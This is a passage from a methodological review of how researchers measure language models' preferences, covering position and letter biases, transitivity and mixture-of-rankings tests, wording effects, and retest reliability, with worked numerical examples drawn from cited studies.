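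The first author also said, without giving figures, that the exchange rates came much closer to 1 when models could reason before answering. The author compared this to the difference between people's intuitive and deliberate judgements, and agreed that models do not have a single utility function. If so, the ten-to-one rates describe GPT-4o's immediate answers to one kind of question.

### Does always answering "A" mean indifference?

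The choices also showed strong position effects, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a way for a model to express indifference when it has to choose. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000. When they had no clear favourite, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B".

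Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into a 50% choice rate. Across a wide range of models, this helped the fitted scales predict choices left out of the fitting. It also agrees with what Buchanan and Foster found for identical and unequal portfolios.

"Indifference" is probably too strong a word, though. GPT-4o might have answered "A" for many amounts between $1,000 and $10,000, and it can hardly value the car equally with each of them. A simpler explanation is that one option gets a fixed bonus to its score because of its position, and this bonus decides the answer whenever the two options' scores would otherwise differ by less than the bonus. Averaging would improve the fit in this case too.

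The difference matters because averaging can hide small preferences. Under the random utility formula from the first section, if two options differ by 1 and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 3, the better option wins 98% of the time when it is first (a total gap of 4) and 12% when it is second (a gap of −2). The average is 55%, compared with 73% without the position bonus. A weak novelty effect would shrink in the same way.

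In this example, a researcher could recover the true gap by averaging the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of the rates. The log-odds are 4 and −2, which average to 1. This does not work directly when a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, because the log-odds are then infinite.

### Whether one ranking is enough

A single scale can predict most of a model's choices and still miss a pattern in the rest. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for such a pattern in seven models with publicly available weights. The models compared every pair of 50 items in each of four tasks. Two tasks had correct answers and asked which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two asked which joke is funnier and which person a runaway car should sacrifice. The researchers used four prompts,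 presented the items in both orders and labelled them with randomly chosen letters.

Their test relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the higher of those two rates:

p(x, z) ≥ max( p(x, y), p(y, z) )

If x beats y 70% of the time and y beats z 60% of the time, x should beat z at least 70% of the time. Choices meet this condition whenever each item has one fixed score and every item has the same amount of noise.

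Chance alone can sometimes make choice rates fall short of what a single ranking requires. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted the closest statistical model that used a single ranking, simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it, and compared the simulated shortfalls with the real one. The real shortfall was larger than chance would explain in nearly every combination of language model and task. This held when they analysed each prompt and order separately, so averaging over these cannot be the whole explanation. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

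Within a single prompt and order, the typical excess shortfall ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to about 9 points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas. A single ranking therefore approximates the choices very well in the first case and rather poorly in the second.

Chawla and colleagues present the result as evidence against scales like the one in *Utility Engineering*, but a Thurstonian model can break strong stochastic transitivity if its noise differs between items. For example, a vaguely described third task with an average score of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 3 could be added to the creature and the report from the earlier example. The creature beats the report 90% of the time, the report beats the third task 53% of the time, and the creature beats the third task 65% of the time. A single ranking produced all these choices, yet strong stochastic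 transitivity requires the last figure to be at least 90%.

GPT-OSS 20B's cycle is harder to reconcile with a single scale of value. In a Thurstonian model, the item with the higher average always wins more than half the time, whatever the noise, so majority choices cannot form a cycle. But the overall shortfall combines such cycles with milder violations, and only the cycles are evidence against *Utility Engineering*'s more flexible scale.

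Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for elections in the eighteenth century. Suppose a model follows each of these rankings a third of the time:

- creature, report, poem
- report, poem, creature
- poem, creature, report

The creature then beats the report, the report beats the poem, and the poem beats the creature, each 67% of the time. These results form a cycle, although none of the three rankings contains one.

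To look for such rankings, the researchers fitted a mixture model, in which the chance of choosing i over j is

p(i, j) = Σ_k π_k [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk))) ]

On each occasion the model follows ranking k with probability π_k. It then picks either option with equal probability in a fraction α_k of cases, and otherwise chooses according to that ranking's scores θ. Using several rankings predicted left-out pairs at least as well as using a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and moral dilemmas.

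The models needed between one and almost five rankings, weighted by how often they used each one. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one for every task except the jokes, where it needed about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed 4.9 for the moral dilemmas, but that figure is doubtful because the fitting allowed at most five rankings and was less reliable at five in tests on artificial data.

A model whose choices fit more than one ranking does not necessarily have more than one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in population in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues reasonably attribute this to confusion about particular cities. Similar confusion could affect choices in the moral dilemmas, where there is no census to check them against. A model's choices could also look like a mixture of two rankings if it sometimes judged options by their content and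 sometimes by how surprising they were.

For Gemma 4 31B, the transitivity test rejected a single ranking even on the three tasks where the mixture model found only one. Something other than a mixture of rankings must therefore cause at least some of the violations of transitivity, and unequal noise is an obvious candidate.

### A stricter test of moral rankings

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of a mixture more directly by asking five models which of two moral violations was worse. The violations came from seven categories, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, which form 21 pairs. Each model compared every pair at six levels of severity and in both orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in all. The researchers read each model's probabilities for the two answers directly, so there was no sampling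 noise.

The studies tested whether one ranking could explain at least half of the choices for every pair, and whether any mixture of rankings could produce the observed choice rates. Neither condition implies the other, and strong stochastic transitivity is a third condition, distinct from both. The table shows all three applied to invented choice rates.

| x over y, y over z, x over z | One ranking by majority | Strong stochastic transitivity | Some mixture of rankings |
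|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 80% | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 90%, 53%, 65% | Fits | Fails | Fits |
| 67%, 67%, 33% | Fails | Fails | Fits |
| 100%, 100%, 50% | Fits | Fails | Fails |

The last row fails the mixture test because if x always ranks above y, and y always ranks above z, then x must always rank above z.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the choices fitted a single ranking, whereas coin tosses would produce a consistent ranking of seven items only about once in 400 attempts. But the model followed the ranking at least 90% of the time for every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted any mixture of rankings.

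That last figure appears to conflict with Chawla and colleagues' findings. This may be because they fitted their mixtures to answers pooled across prompts and orders, whereas Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. Some of the "rankings" in the pooled data could be responses to a particular prompt or position. The two studies also used different standards. A mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking does and still fail the stricter test, which requires it to reproduce every choice rate exactly.

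Wasson and colleagues show that pooling can mislead. When they averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were almost the same, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match that of any individual set. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its individual sets did.

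Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may be minor, because one swap between two nearly equal categories is enough to change a ranking of seven. Others were drastic. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least bad.

Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders, which may explain some of the consistency they found, but their choice of outcomes probably matters more. Three outcomes drawn from a list that includes kayaks, interest rates and asteroid strikes will usually differ greatly in value, so cycles should be rare. Wasson and colleagues compared violations of similar severity, where small biases can more easily reverse a choice. They also turned reasoning off, and models that reason before answering may be more consistent.

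### When the answer is a price

A ranking gives only the order of the options. The exchange rates in *Utility Engineering* also depend on the distances between options, which are harder to measure consistently. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) examined such distances in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* by asking six models for amounts of money. Each prompt described a person's tastes, and the model estimated what that person would pay for flights, apartments or hotel rooms, so the study did not measure the models' own preferences.

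The researchers asked for each estimate in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for a single item, and they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to like it exactly as much as another. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $300 for a flight listed at $220, and up to $400 for another listed at $360. The first price is $80 below the person's limit and the second is $40 below, so the second flight would have to become $40 cheaper to be equally attractive. If the model instead answers that the second could cost $20 more, the two answers differ by $60 and favour different flights.

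Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. The two methods' results differed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2 to 13%. Even the best-fitting set of values missed the average answers by about 2 to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45% for hotels. Because the disagreement was consistent, asking each question more often would not have removed it.

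These errors may come from guessing what a stranger wants, so they are only indirect evidence about models' own preferences. Still, they resemble the change in GPT-4o's exchange rates, where a new wording altered the size of the gaps much more than the order of the groups. They also resemble the preference reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets. Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so it is unclear whether the models were less consistent than the people they were standing in for.

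## Experiments that change only order, labels or wording

If swapping the order of two options changes which one the model chooses, the model may have no preference between them, or a preference too weak to outweigh its bias toward one position.

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (*Fragile Preferences*, 2025) proposed a way to tell these cases apart and tested it on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. These models are now old, so the method is more useful today than the results.

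### Robust and fragile preferences

The method compares choices at two temperatures. At a temperature of 0, a model gives its highest-scoring answer almost every time. If a researcher presents both orders equally often, the model either chooses the same option in both orders or switches with the order, which gives each option an average of 50%. At a temperature of 1, the answers vary, so a slightly higher score for one option can show up as a choice rate above 50%.

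| | Choice rate over both orders at temperature 0 | Choice rate over both orders at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile preference | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifference | About 50% | 50% |

Yin and colleagues illustrate a fragile preference with two options, a and b. Option a has a utility of 5 and b has 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. At temperature 0, a wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when it is first, and b wins by 5.3 to 5 when it is first. If both orders are used equally often, each option wins half the time, even though b has the higher utility.

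Temperature 1 adds noise to the score of the first option, drawn evenly from the range −0.4 to 0.4. When a is first, it wins if the noise is at least −0.1, which covers 0.5 of the 0.8-wide range, or 62.5% of draws. When b is first, it wins if the noise is at least −0.3, which covers 0.7 of the range, or 87.5% of draws. Averaged over both orders, b wins (37.5% + 87.5%)/2 = 62.5% of the time, so the hidden preference for b becomes visible.

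If the better option leads by g and being listed first adds δ, the preference is robust when g is greater than δ and fragile when g is between 0 and δ. Fragility therefore depends on the prompt as well as the preference. For example, a lead of 0.1 is robust under a prompt with a position bonus of 0.05 but fragile under one with a bonus above 0.1.

In the main test, three models chose the better of two wall colours for a child's room. Each model had one pair of colours at each of four quality levels, making twelve pairs in total. At temperature 0, the choices seemed to depend on order for all twelve pairs, because the model picked the same position at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, the models showed a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve pairs.

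The result of twelve out of twelve is less striking than it looks, because Yin and colleagues deliberately picked pairs in which neither colour won consistently. The eight pairs are better evidence, since they show that a model can still have a preference even when its answer flips with the order. The remaining four pairs do not demonstrate indifference, because with 50 draws in each order, the test could easily miss a true rate of 55%.

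Detection would be harder with a real language model than in this example. With the kind of noise found in language models, described in the first section, the same lead of 0.1 and bonus of 0.2 would result in b being chosen only about 52.5% of the time over both orders. Roughly 1,600 draws would be needed for that rate to be two standard errors above 50%.

Another difficulty is that some newer models, such as GPT-5 Mini, do not let users change the temperature. Blumer and colleagues varied it for three other models and found that it hardly mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first-listed of two names 82% of the time at temperatures of 0.1, 0.7 and 1. Its answer to any one prompt was probably almost fixed even at temperature 1, leaving little randomness that could reveal a weak preference. When a model's weights are public, researchers can avoid this problem by reading the scores of the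 two answers directly, as Buchanan and Foster did.

### Position or letter?

Claude Haiku 4.5's 82% is a position effect that letter labels can't explain, because the models in that study replied with the name itself. GPT-5 Mini chose the first-listed name only 51% of the time. When the same models chose between invented cities, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the first 51% of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 39%, so the name results don't show that Claude Haiku 4.5 is biased and GPT-5 Mini is not.

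A model's position bias can also reverse when the same test uses a different answer format. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini leaned towards the first-listed option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its answer freely, but towards the last-listed option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by 23.3 points in a yes-or-no question.

Researchers disagree about how much letter labels affect a model's choices beyond the effect of position. According to *GYROval* (2026), one earlier study found that the letter matters more than the position, and another found that 43 models favoured "A" even when the researchers randomised the order. But Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with randomly selected labels and saw no meaningful difference in the portfolio choices they were testing. The effect probably varies with the model and the task, so measuring it in a given case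 requires varying the letter and the position separately.

Suppose the creature leads the report by 1 on the scale of log-odds, the first position adds 0.8, and the letter A adds 1.2. These invented numbers give four results:

| Creature's position | Creature's letter | Log-odds | Choice rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1 + 0.8 + 1.2 = 3.0 | 95% |
| First | B | 1 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6 | 65% |
| Second | A | 1 − 0.8 + 1.2 = 1.4 | 80% |
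| Second | B | 1 − 0.8 − 1.2 = −1.0 | 27% |

The usual swap compares only the top and bottom rows, because the option listed first always has the letter A. Averaging the log-odds from those two rows gives the correct lead, (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Half the difference between them, (3 + 1)/2 = 2, is the combined bonus for coming first and having the letter A. All four rows are needed to find that 0.8 of this bonus comes from position.

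Separating the effects of position and letter doesn't change the estimate of how strongly the model favours the creature, but the letter's effect of 1.2 disappears in a list without letters. If the two effects were equal and opposite, the usual swap would suggest that the model had no bias.

### Position decides the close calls

Buchanan and Foster gave seven open-weight models pairs of portfolios, swapped the order of each pair, and counted a choice as decided by position if the model picked the same slot both times. Position decided none of the 1,260 comparisons in which one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It decided 14% of comparisons when the higher return came with a higher risk, and 42% when the two portfolios were equal on the model's own fitted scale.

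This supports the view that position acts mainly as a tie-breaker. But a model can also treat two options as close because it has not noticed that one is useless. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* gives an example from a test with 960 investment prompts, each offering $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Without a deadline, the small model Qwen3-4B preferred the same option in either order.

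The researchers then added a deadline of between one and five years, so that only the six-month option could pay out in time. Although this should have made the choice easier, Qwen3-4B picked the ten-year option 47 to 53% of the time, because it now chose by the option's position. Neither the size of the reward nor the style of the labels had much effect. The most capable models in the test, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. Qwen3-4B could therefore pass the order test on one question and fail it on a closely related one.

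*Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a method that estimates a model's bias towards each option letter from a few questions and uses that estimate to correct its answers to the rest. To make the estimate, the method puts the options of those few questions in every possible order. This saves many queries, but it works only if the bias stays about the same from question to question.

A model's bias towards the first or second option often changes with the options being compared. In the colour test, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first of two good colours and the second of two poor ones. Buchanan and Foster found that Qwen 3 8B's average bias was 0.3 towards the first option for one set of portfolio pairs and about 1 towards the second for pairs drawn at random from the same range. It is therefore safer to test every pair in both orders.

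### When an average of 50% hides a fixed answer

Swapping the order of every pair can hide a model's bias toward one letter. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) point out in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that a model that always gives the same letter averages 50%, which looks like balanced judgement. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" twenty times out of twenty in both orders, and so scored exactly 50%.

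Won and colleagues say a model has a position lock on a dilemma when its most common letter is the same in both orders of the options. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which two values conflict, with 20 draws in each order, and found that the rate of position lock depended on how they accessed the model. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 61% of the dilemmas through a subscription command-line tool, 39% through the direct programming interface, and 22% with reasoning switched on. DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 100% to 22%.

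An indifferent model will sometimes look locked by chance, favoring the same option in both orders. Twenty coin tosses split evenly about 17.6% of the time, so the probability of a majority in both orders is 0.824², or 68%. Half of those pairs of majorities will agree, so the expected lock rate is 34%, or about 6 of 18 dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 locked on 11 of 18, and chance is an unlikely explanation for that many. Claude Sonnet 5 locked on 9 in the same tool, which Won and colleagues rightly treat as inconclusive.

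A low average decisiveness score is therefore hard to interpret on its own. The study scores a model from 0, for an even split on every dilemma, to 1, for unanimous choices. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.34 overall through the command-line tool, which suggests weak preferences, but it was fairly decisive on the dilemmas where its answers followed the content. It scored 0.62 on those and 0.17 on the locked dilemmas.

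A lock may still hide a fragile preference. Yin and colleagues' method cannot show whether it does in Claude Opus 4.8, because the model has no temperature setting. Having the model reason first reduces the lock, but it is an imperfect substitute because the answer may reflect different considerations from an immediate one. Won and colleagues do not treat the answer after reasoning as the model's true preference.

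Reasoning doesn't always reduce position bias either. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their thinking before choosing a portfolio, the bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth about 4.5 percentage points of extra expected return without an explanation and about 14 with one. The bias of Qwen 3 8B also changed direction.

### Separating features that come together

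After controlling for position, the researcher still has to find out what the model is responding to. Blumer and colleagues checked their numbers, names and cities for 29 surface features, such as length, alphabetical order, the share of vowels and whether a number is prime.

The simplest measure is a win rate, meaning how often an item with the feature beats one without it. Win rates can mislead because features overlap. A larger number often has a larger sum of digits, for example, and a model that cared only about size would seem to like high digit sums as well. Blumer and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the contribution of each feature while allowing for the others. In this model, the odds that an item wins are proportional to

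exp(β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … )

Here w is 1 if the item has a feature and 0 if it does not, although features such as length take a range of values, and β is the strength of that feature. Each feature multiplies the odds that the item is chosen. If starting with a vowel multiplied them by 2.2 and coming first multiplied them by 1.5, a name with both advantages would be chosen over an otherwise equal name at odds of 3.3 to 1, or 77% of the time.

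A regression can still be wrong when features nearly always occur together. As a check, the researchers built minimal pairs, which differ in one feature and match as closely as possible on the others they had identified. The regression predicted the new win rates with an average error of about 5 percentage points for numbers and 8 for names.

The check also revealed a preference for multiples of ten that was not visible in the raw figures. Multiples of ten won only 37 to 52% of their ordinary comparisons, depending on the model, but in minimal pairs, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by 31 to 35% over the baseline of one half. They probably did worse in ordinary comparisons because models tended to favour primes and high digit sums, while a multiple of ten is never prime and ends in a zero, which keeps its digit sum down.

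Minimal pairs can control only for features that somebody has thought of, and nobody has a complete list of the ways two tasks differ.

### How wording switches features on and off

Blumer and colleagues tested 14 combinations of model and item type, using 50 paraphrases of the question. In 12 of them, win rates varied between paraphrases more than sampling noise would explain. Both exceptions involved Gemini 3 Flash. Wording accounted for 1–20% of the total variation, so its influence was usually modest, but it could determine whether a particular feature affected the model's choices.

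Some effects of wording are easy to explain. When asked which item it "would put first", the model overwhelmingly picked the name or city that comes first in the alphabet. It seemed to favour the first-listed option when given a command, and the second when a phrase such as "in your opinion" was inserted in the middle of a question. Other effects are harder to explain. "Please identify your preferred option" looks like a neutral request, but it also produced unusual results.

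Wording also affects how consistent the choices look. Blumer and colleagues estimated how many choices they would have to reverse to make them all fit one ranking. For choices between numbers, they would have to reverse a third when the model was asked which number it would "personally fancy", but only 0.2% when it was asked which it would put first. The second wording gave an almost perfect ranking, probably because the model was sorting the numbers. Selecting the wording with the most consistent answers would therefore have meant using the one that measured preference least.

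Buchanan and Foster tested three wordings of their portfolio question, correcting for position each time. They summarised each model's choices with a number for risk aversion, which reflects how much expected return the model gives up to avoid risk. For Gemma 4 31B, it stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a factor of 60, when the same facts appeared in a compact layout. Both models remained risk-averse in every version, but the strength of Llama's risk aversion depended heavily on how the question was presented.

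### Adding an inferior option

A choice between two options can also change when a third appears, even if the third is worse than both. Buchanan and Foster offered models two portfolios, then offered the same two with a third that had a lower return and a higher risk than either.

In the random utility model, the odds between two options depend only on their own scores, so adding a third option should not change the odds. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A language model can violate it because adding an option changes the prompt, and the model computes new scores for every option in the new prompt.

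Buchanan and Foster measure the change with an index,

index = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

where D is the change in the log-odds between the two original portfolios. An index of 1 means no change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.50, which corresponds to the odds tripling or falling to a third. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to independence, at 0.92. Gemma 4 31B was furthest from it, at 0.12, which corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. (These conversions are rough because each index is an average over many sets of portfolios.)

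Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is unstable. When two comparisons implied an order for three portfolios, the third comparison matched that order at least 95% of the time in eleven of the twelve models and 86% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5.

That holds when the model clearly prefers one option, but when it is close to indifferent, a change in the strength of its preference can also reverse the ranking. If the sea creature beats the report 90% of the time, a threefold change in the odds would move the rate to 96% or 75%, and the creature would stay ahead. If it wins only 60% of the time, the same change could lower the rate to 33%, which would put the report ahead.

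Sensitivity to position and sensitivity to a third option were only weakly correlated (about 0.24) in Buchanan and Foster's figures for twelve models, which gives little support to their suggestion that the two go together. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, was extremely biased when choosing between identical portfolios but changed relatively little when a third was added. Researchers therefore need to test for both.

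### What averaging over both orders leaves in place

Swapping the options reverses the effect of position and changes nothing else about them. In the first section, the creature's choice rate of 90% corresponded to a lead of 2.2. Suppose that, after a perfect correction for position, the lead is made up like this:

content 0.5 + newness 0.8 + salience 0.6 + wording 0.3 = 2.2

The creature is equally new, vivid and attractively described whether it is listed first or second, so the corrected rate is still 90%, compared with the 62% that content alone would have produced.

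Paraphrasing the question would not remove them either, because the options stay the same. When the options are tasks, a researcher can also reword them, which deals with the 0.3 and perhaps some of the 0.6, but not the 0.8.

Averaging the log-odds also assumes that both options gain equally from coming first. If coming first adds 1.0 to the log-odds of choosing the creature but only 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing the report, half of the difference, 0.3, stays in the average and looks like a preference for the creature. A test with two identical options would not reveal this, because they always gain equally.

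Blumer and colleagues found some effects that remained after averaging over both orders and all the paraphrases, but might still be responses to rarity or familiarity. Names with a larger share of rare letters, such as Q and X, won between 68 and 97% of their comparisons. That could be a preference for unusual names, but only about a dozen of the 200 pairs differed in this way, and the result was statistically significant for only two of the five models.

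The results for cities point in the opposite direction. The list of supposedly fictional cities, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had written, included real ancient ones such as Rome and Babylon. Under almost every wording, the model favoured these over names based on medieval trades, such as Wainwright's Wheel. Familiarity may be the reason, but the trade names are also longer, and longer city names lost most of their comparisons. Swapping the order cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it changes neither a name's length nor its familiarity.

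## Asking the same question again, in new words and weeks later

Psychologists check a questionnaire by giving it to the same people twice. If the answers agree, it has good test-retest reliability. If people also answer a reworded version similarly, it has good parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that one well-tested personality questionnaire has a test-retest reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks.

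When people give the same answers eight weeks apart, this points to something lasting in them, because they have had time to forget their first answers and their mood has had time to change. A language model has nothing to forget between fresh conversations, so matching answers are much weaker evidence, and their meaning depends on what the researcher repeats.

| Repetition | What can differ the second time | What agreement measures |
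|---|---|---|
| Same prompt in a fresh conversation | Random draws and small computing differences | How decided the answer to that exact prompt is |
| Same question in new words | The text the model reads | How little the answer depends on wording |
| Same prompt weeks later | The software and settings around the model, and sometimes the model itself | How constant the service is |
| Same prompt to an updated model | The weights | Whether new training left the leaning in place |

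Repeating an offer, rewording it, or waiting a month does not make an option less new to a model with fixed weights, so a novelty effect can persist when the model is retested.

### The same prompt in a fresh conversation

Suppose a model picks the deep-sea creature with probability p. Two independent answers match if both name the creature or both name the report, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

At a temperature of 1, a model that picks the creature 90% of the time gives the same answer on a retest 82% of the time, and one that picks it 60% of the time does so 52% of the time. Retest agreement at this temperature therefore adds no information beyond the choice rate. At a temperature of 0, both models should pick the creature every time, which would make their retest agreement 100%.

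Answers can vary between identical runs even at temperature 0. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found that accuracy on multiple-choice tasks differed by up to 15% between such runs. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the company Thinking Machines that attributes most of the variation to changes in how busy the server is. Servers process requests in batches, and batch size slightly changes how numbers are rounded. The rounding can change the answer only when two options are almost tied, although in a long reply one changed word can alter everything after it.

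LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that removes the variation between runs of the same prompt, but runs about 34% slower on average. With such software, any model would give the same answers when retested on the same prompts at temperature 0, even one whose weights were random numbers. High retest agreement at temperature 0 is therefore weak evidence of a value. Low agreement would be more informative, because it would suggest that many of the choices were close to ties.

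Some retests do not reach the model. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* warns that research software may store a reply and return it when the same prompt comes up again. Consistency also depends on the interface. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking repeated its moral judgements 95.6% of the time through the programming interface and 90.6% through the chat interface. On one test of common sense, the figures were 95.9% and 77.5%.

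Good reliability in one model doesn't guarantee it in another either. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models answer two survey questions ten times on behalf of each of 340 respondents. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

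### Five versions of the same dilemma

In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) measured retest agreement and agreement between versions in eight models. Each prompt named two of ten basic values, such as security and hedonism, and specified a setting, a level of severity and a deadline. The model had to invent a matching dilemma and then choose between the two values. Lee ran five versions of each combination at temperature 0.

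When Lee sent the same prompts again, the models repeated their choices 91.7 to 98.6% of the time. But they chose the same value in all five versions of a dilemma in only 57.4 to 69.2% of cases. Lee concludes that the instability comes mainly from how the dilemma is told and only slightly from randomness.

That is probably right, but the two results are on different scales. The first counts matching pairs of answers, while the second requires five answers to match. To compare them, suppose that every version produces the model's usual answer with the same probability p. All five then match with a probability of about p⁵. For the least consistent model, p⁵ = 0.574, so p is 0.895, and two versions agree with probability

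0.895² + 0.105² = 0.81

For the most consistent model, p is 0.929 and the result is 87%, so the comparable figures are 92 to 99% for identical prompts and 81 to 87% for different versions.

Equal p is a doubtful assumption, because some choices are closer than others. Lee's models were most consistent on pairs such as hedonism against universalism (concern for all people and nature) and least consistent on pairs such as security against universalism. But we can put bounds on pairwise agreement without assuming anything about p. Any set that is not unanimous splits either 4–1, with six of its ten pairs matching, or 3–2, with four matching. Pairwise agreement is therefore between 74 and 83% for the least consistent model and between 82 and 88% for the most consistent. Even 88% is below the lowest retest figure, so the gap is real, though much smaller than it first looks.

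Lee also reports that at least three of the five versions agreed in 100% of sets, and takes this as confirmation that the models have genuine preferences. But with five answers and only two options, at least three must always agree, so random answers would also score 100%.

It is less clear how much of the gap comes from wording. The models wrote their own scenarios, so the five versions were five different dilemmas about the same two values, and even a person with firm values might decide them differently. Lee points out the opposite risk, that a model may write stories that favour the value it already leans towards. The position of the options may also contribute. Lee balanced the letters A and B across the whole benchmark but does not state whether they changed places within a set of five.

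Lee puts the retest three to four weeks after the first test and dates the results to between 16 March and 10 April 2026. But Lee first accessed Gemma 4 on 9 April and Qwen 3.5 on 10 April, so a retest three weeks later could not have fallen within that period. Either the interval was shorter for these two models or their retests came after the stated end of the study. The temperature used for GPT-5 Nano is also uncertain, because *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set it.

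### Questionnaires written for people

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of self-written scenarios by using fixed questions. They gave 17 models three established questionnaires, on sexism, racism and morality, and then reworded every item. Most models kept their answers about as often as 150 people in the United States did. The people answered both versions in one sitting, though, so some may have remembered their first answers.

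The models changed their answers much more often when Jung and colleagues listed the options in reverse, from "5: strongly agree" down to "1: strongly disagree". Each number kept its meaning, so the answers should not have changed. But Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism questionnaire, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism questionnaire, roughly what random answers on a scale of five or six points would give. Most of the other models were also far from fully consistent. By comparison, most models kept at least 75% of their answers when the prompt ended in a question mark instead of a colon.

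Rewording a question cannot reveal that a model always picks the second answer on the list, because the model gives the same reply to every paraphrase and so looks perfectly reliable. Reversing the list would expose that habit, but it would not expose a model that always replies "4". To catch that, a researcher needs statements with opposite meanings. *From Prompts to Constructs* cites models that agreed that they were introverts and also that they were extroverts.

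Reliable answers may also fail to predict how a model behaves in other tasks. Jung and colleagues had the models write reference letters and recommend neighbourhoods to people looking for a home. Models that scored lower for sexism and racism on the questionnaires tended to show more of both in these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth. The questionnaires may have measured how well a model recognises a sensitive question.

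A score that is steady under one prompt can also change under another. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to four models and two agent systems. The scores hardly varied over five neutral repetitions. When the prompt placed the model in a bar, Claude Sonnet 4's scores rose by as much as 7 points on a scale with a maximum of 60, and one agent system's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. The prompts told the models to take the situation into account, so these changes may reflect instruction-following more than an unstable character.

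Studies that compare whole profiles report much higher stability. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' value profiles correlated at 0.954 to 0.991 when the questionnaire changed language. This is compatible with Lee, because a correlation between profiles can stay high while many single answers change, as long as the most and least favoured values stay where they are. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated items from −10 to 10 in groups of ten. The rating of a single item varied with a standard deviation of about 2.5, depending on which other items were in the group, but each item's average rating was highly reliable. A researcher can therefore trust a ranking of averages even if they can't predict the model's next answer.

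### Stability that comes from calculation

Some recent models hardly react to rewording. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The tokens had no stated use. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it is equally likely to take either option. They then rewrote the prompt in 37 ways and, separately, added 31 sentences that should not matter, such as a note that a financial adviser would review the answer.

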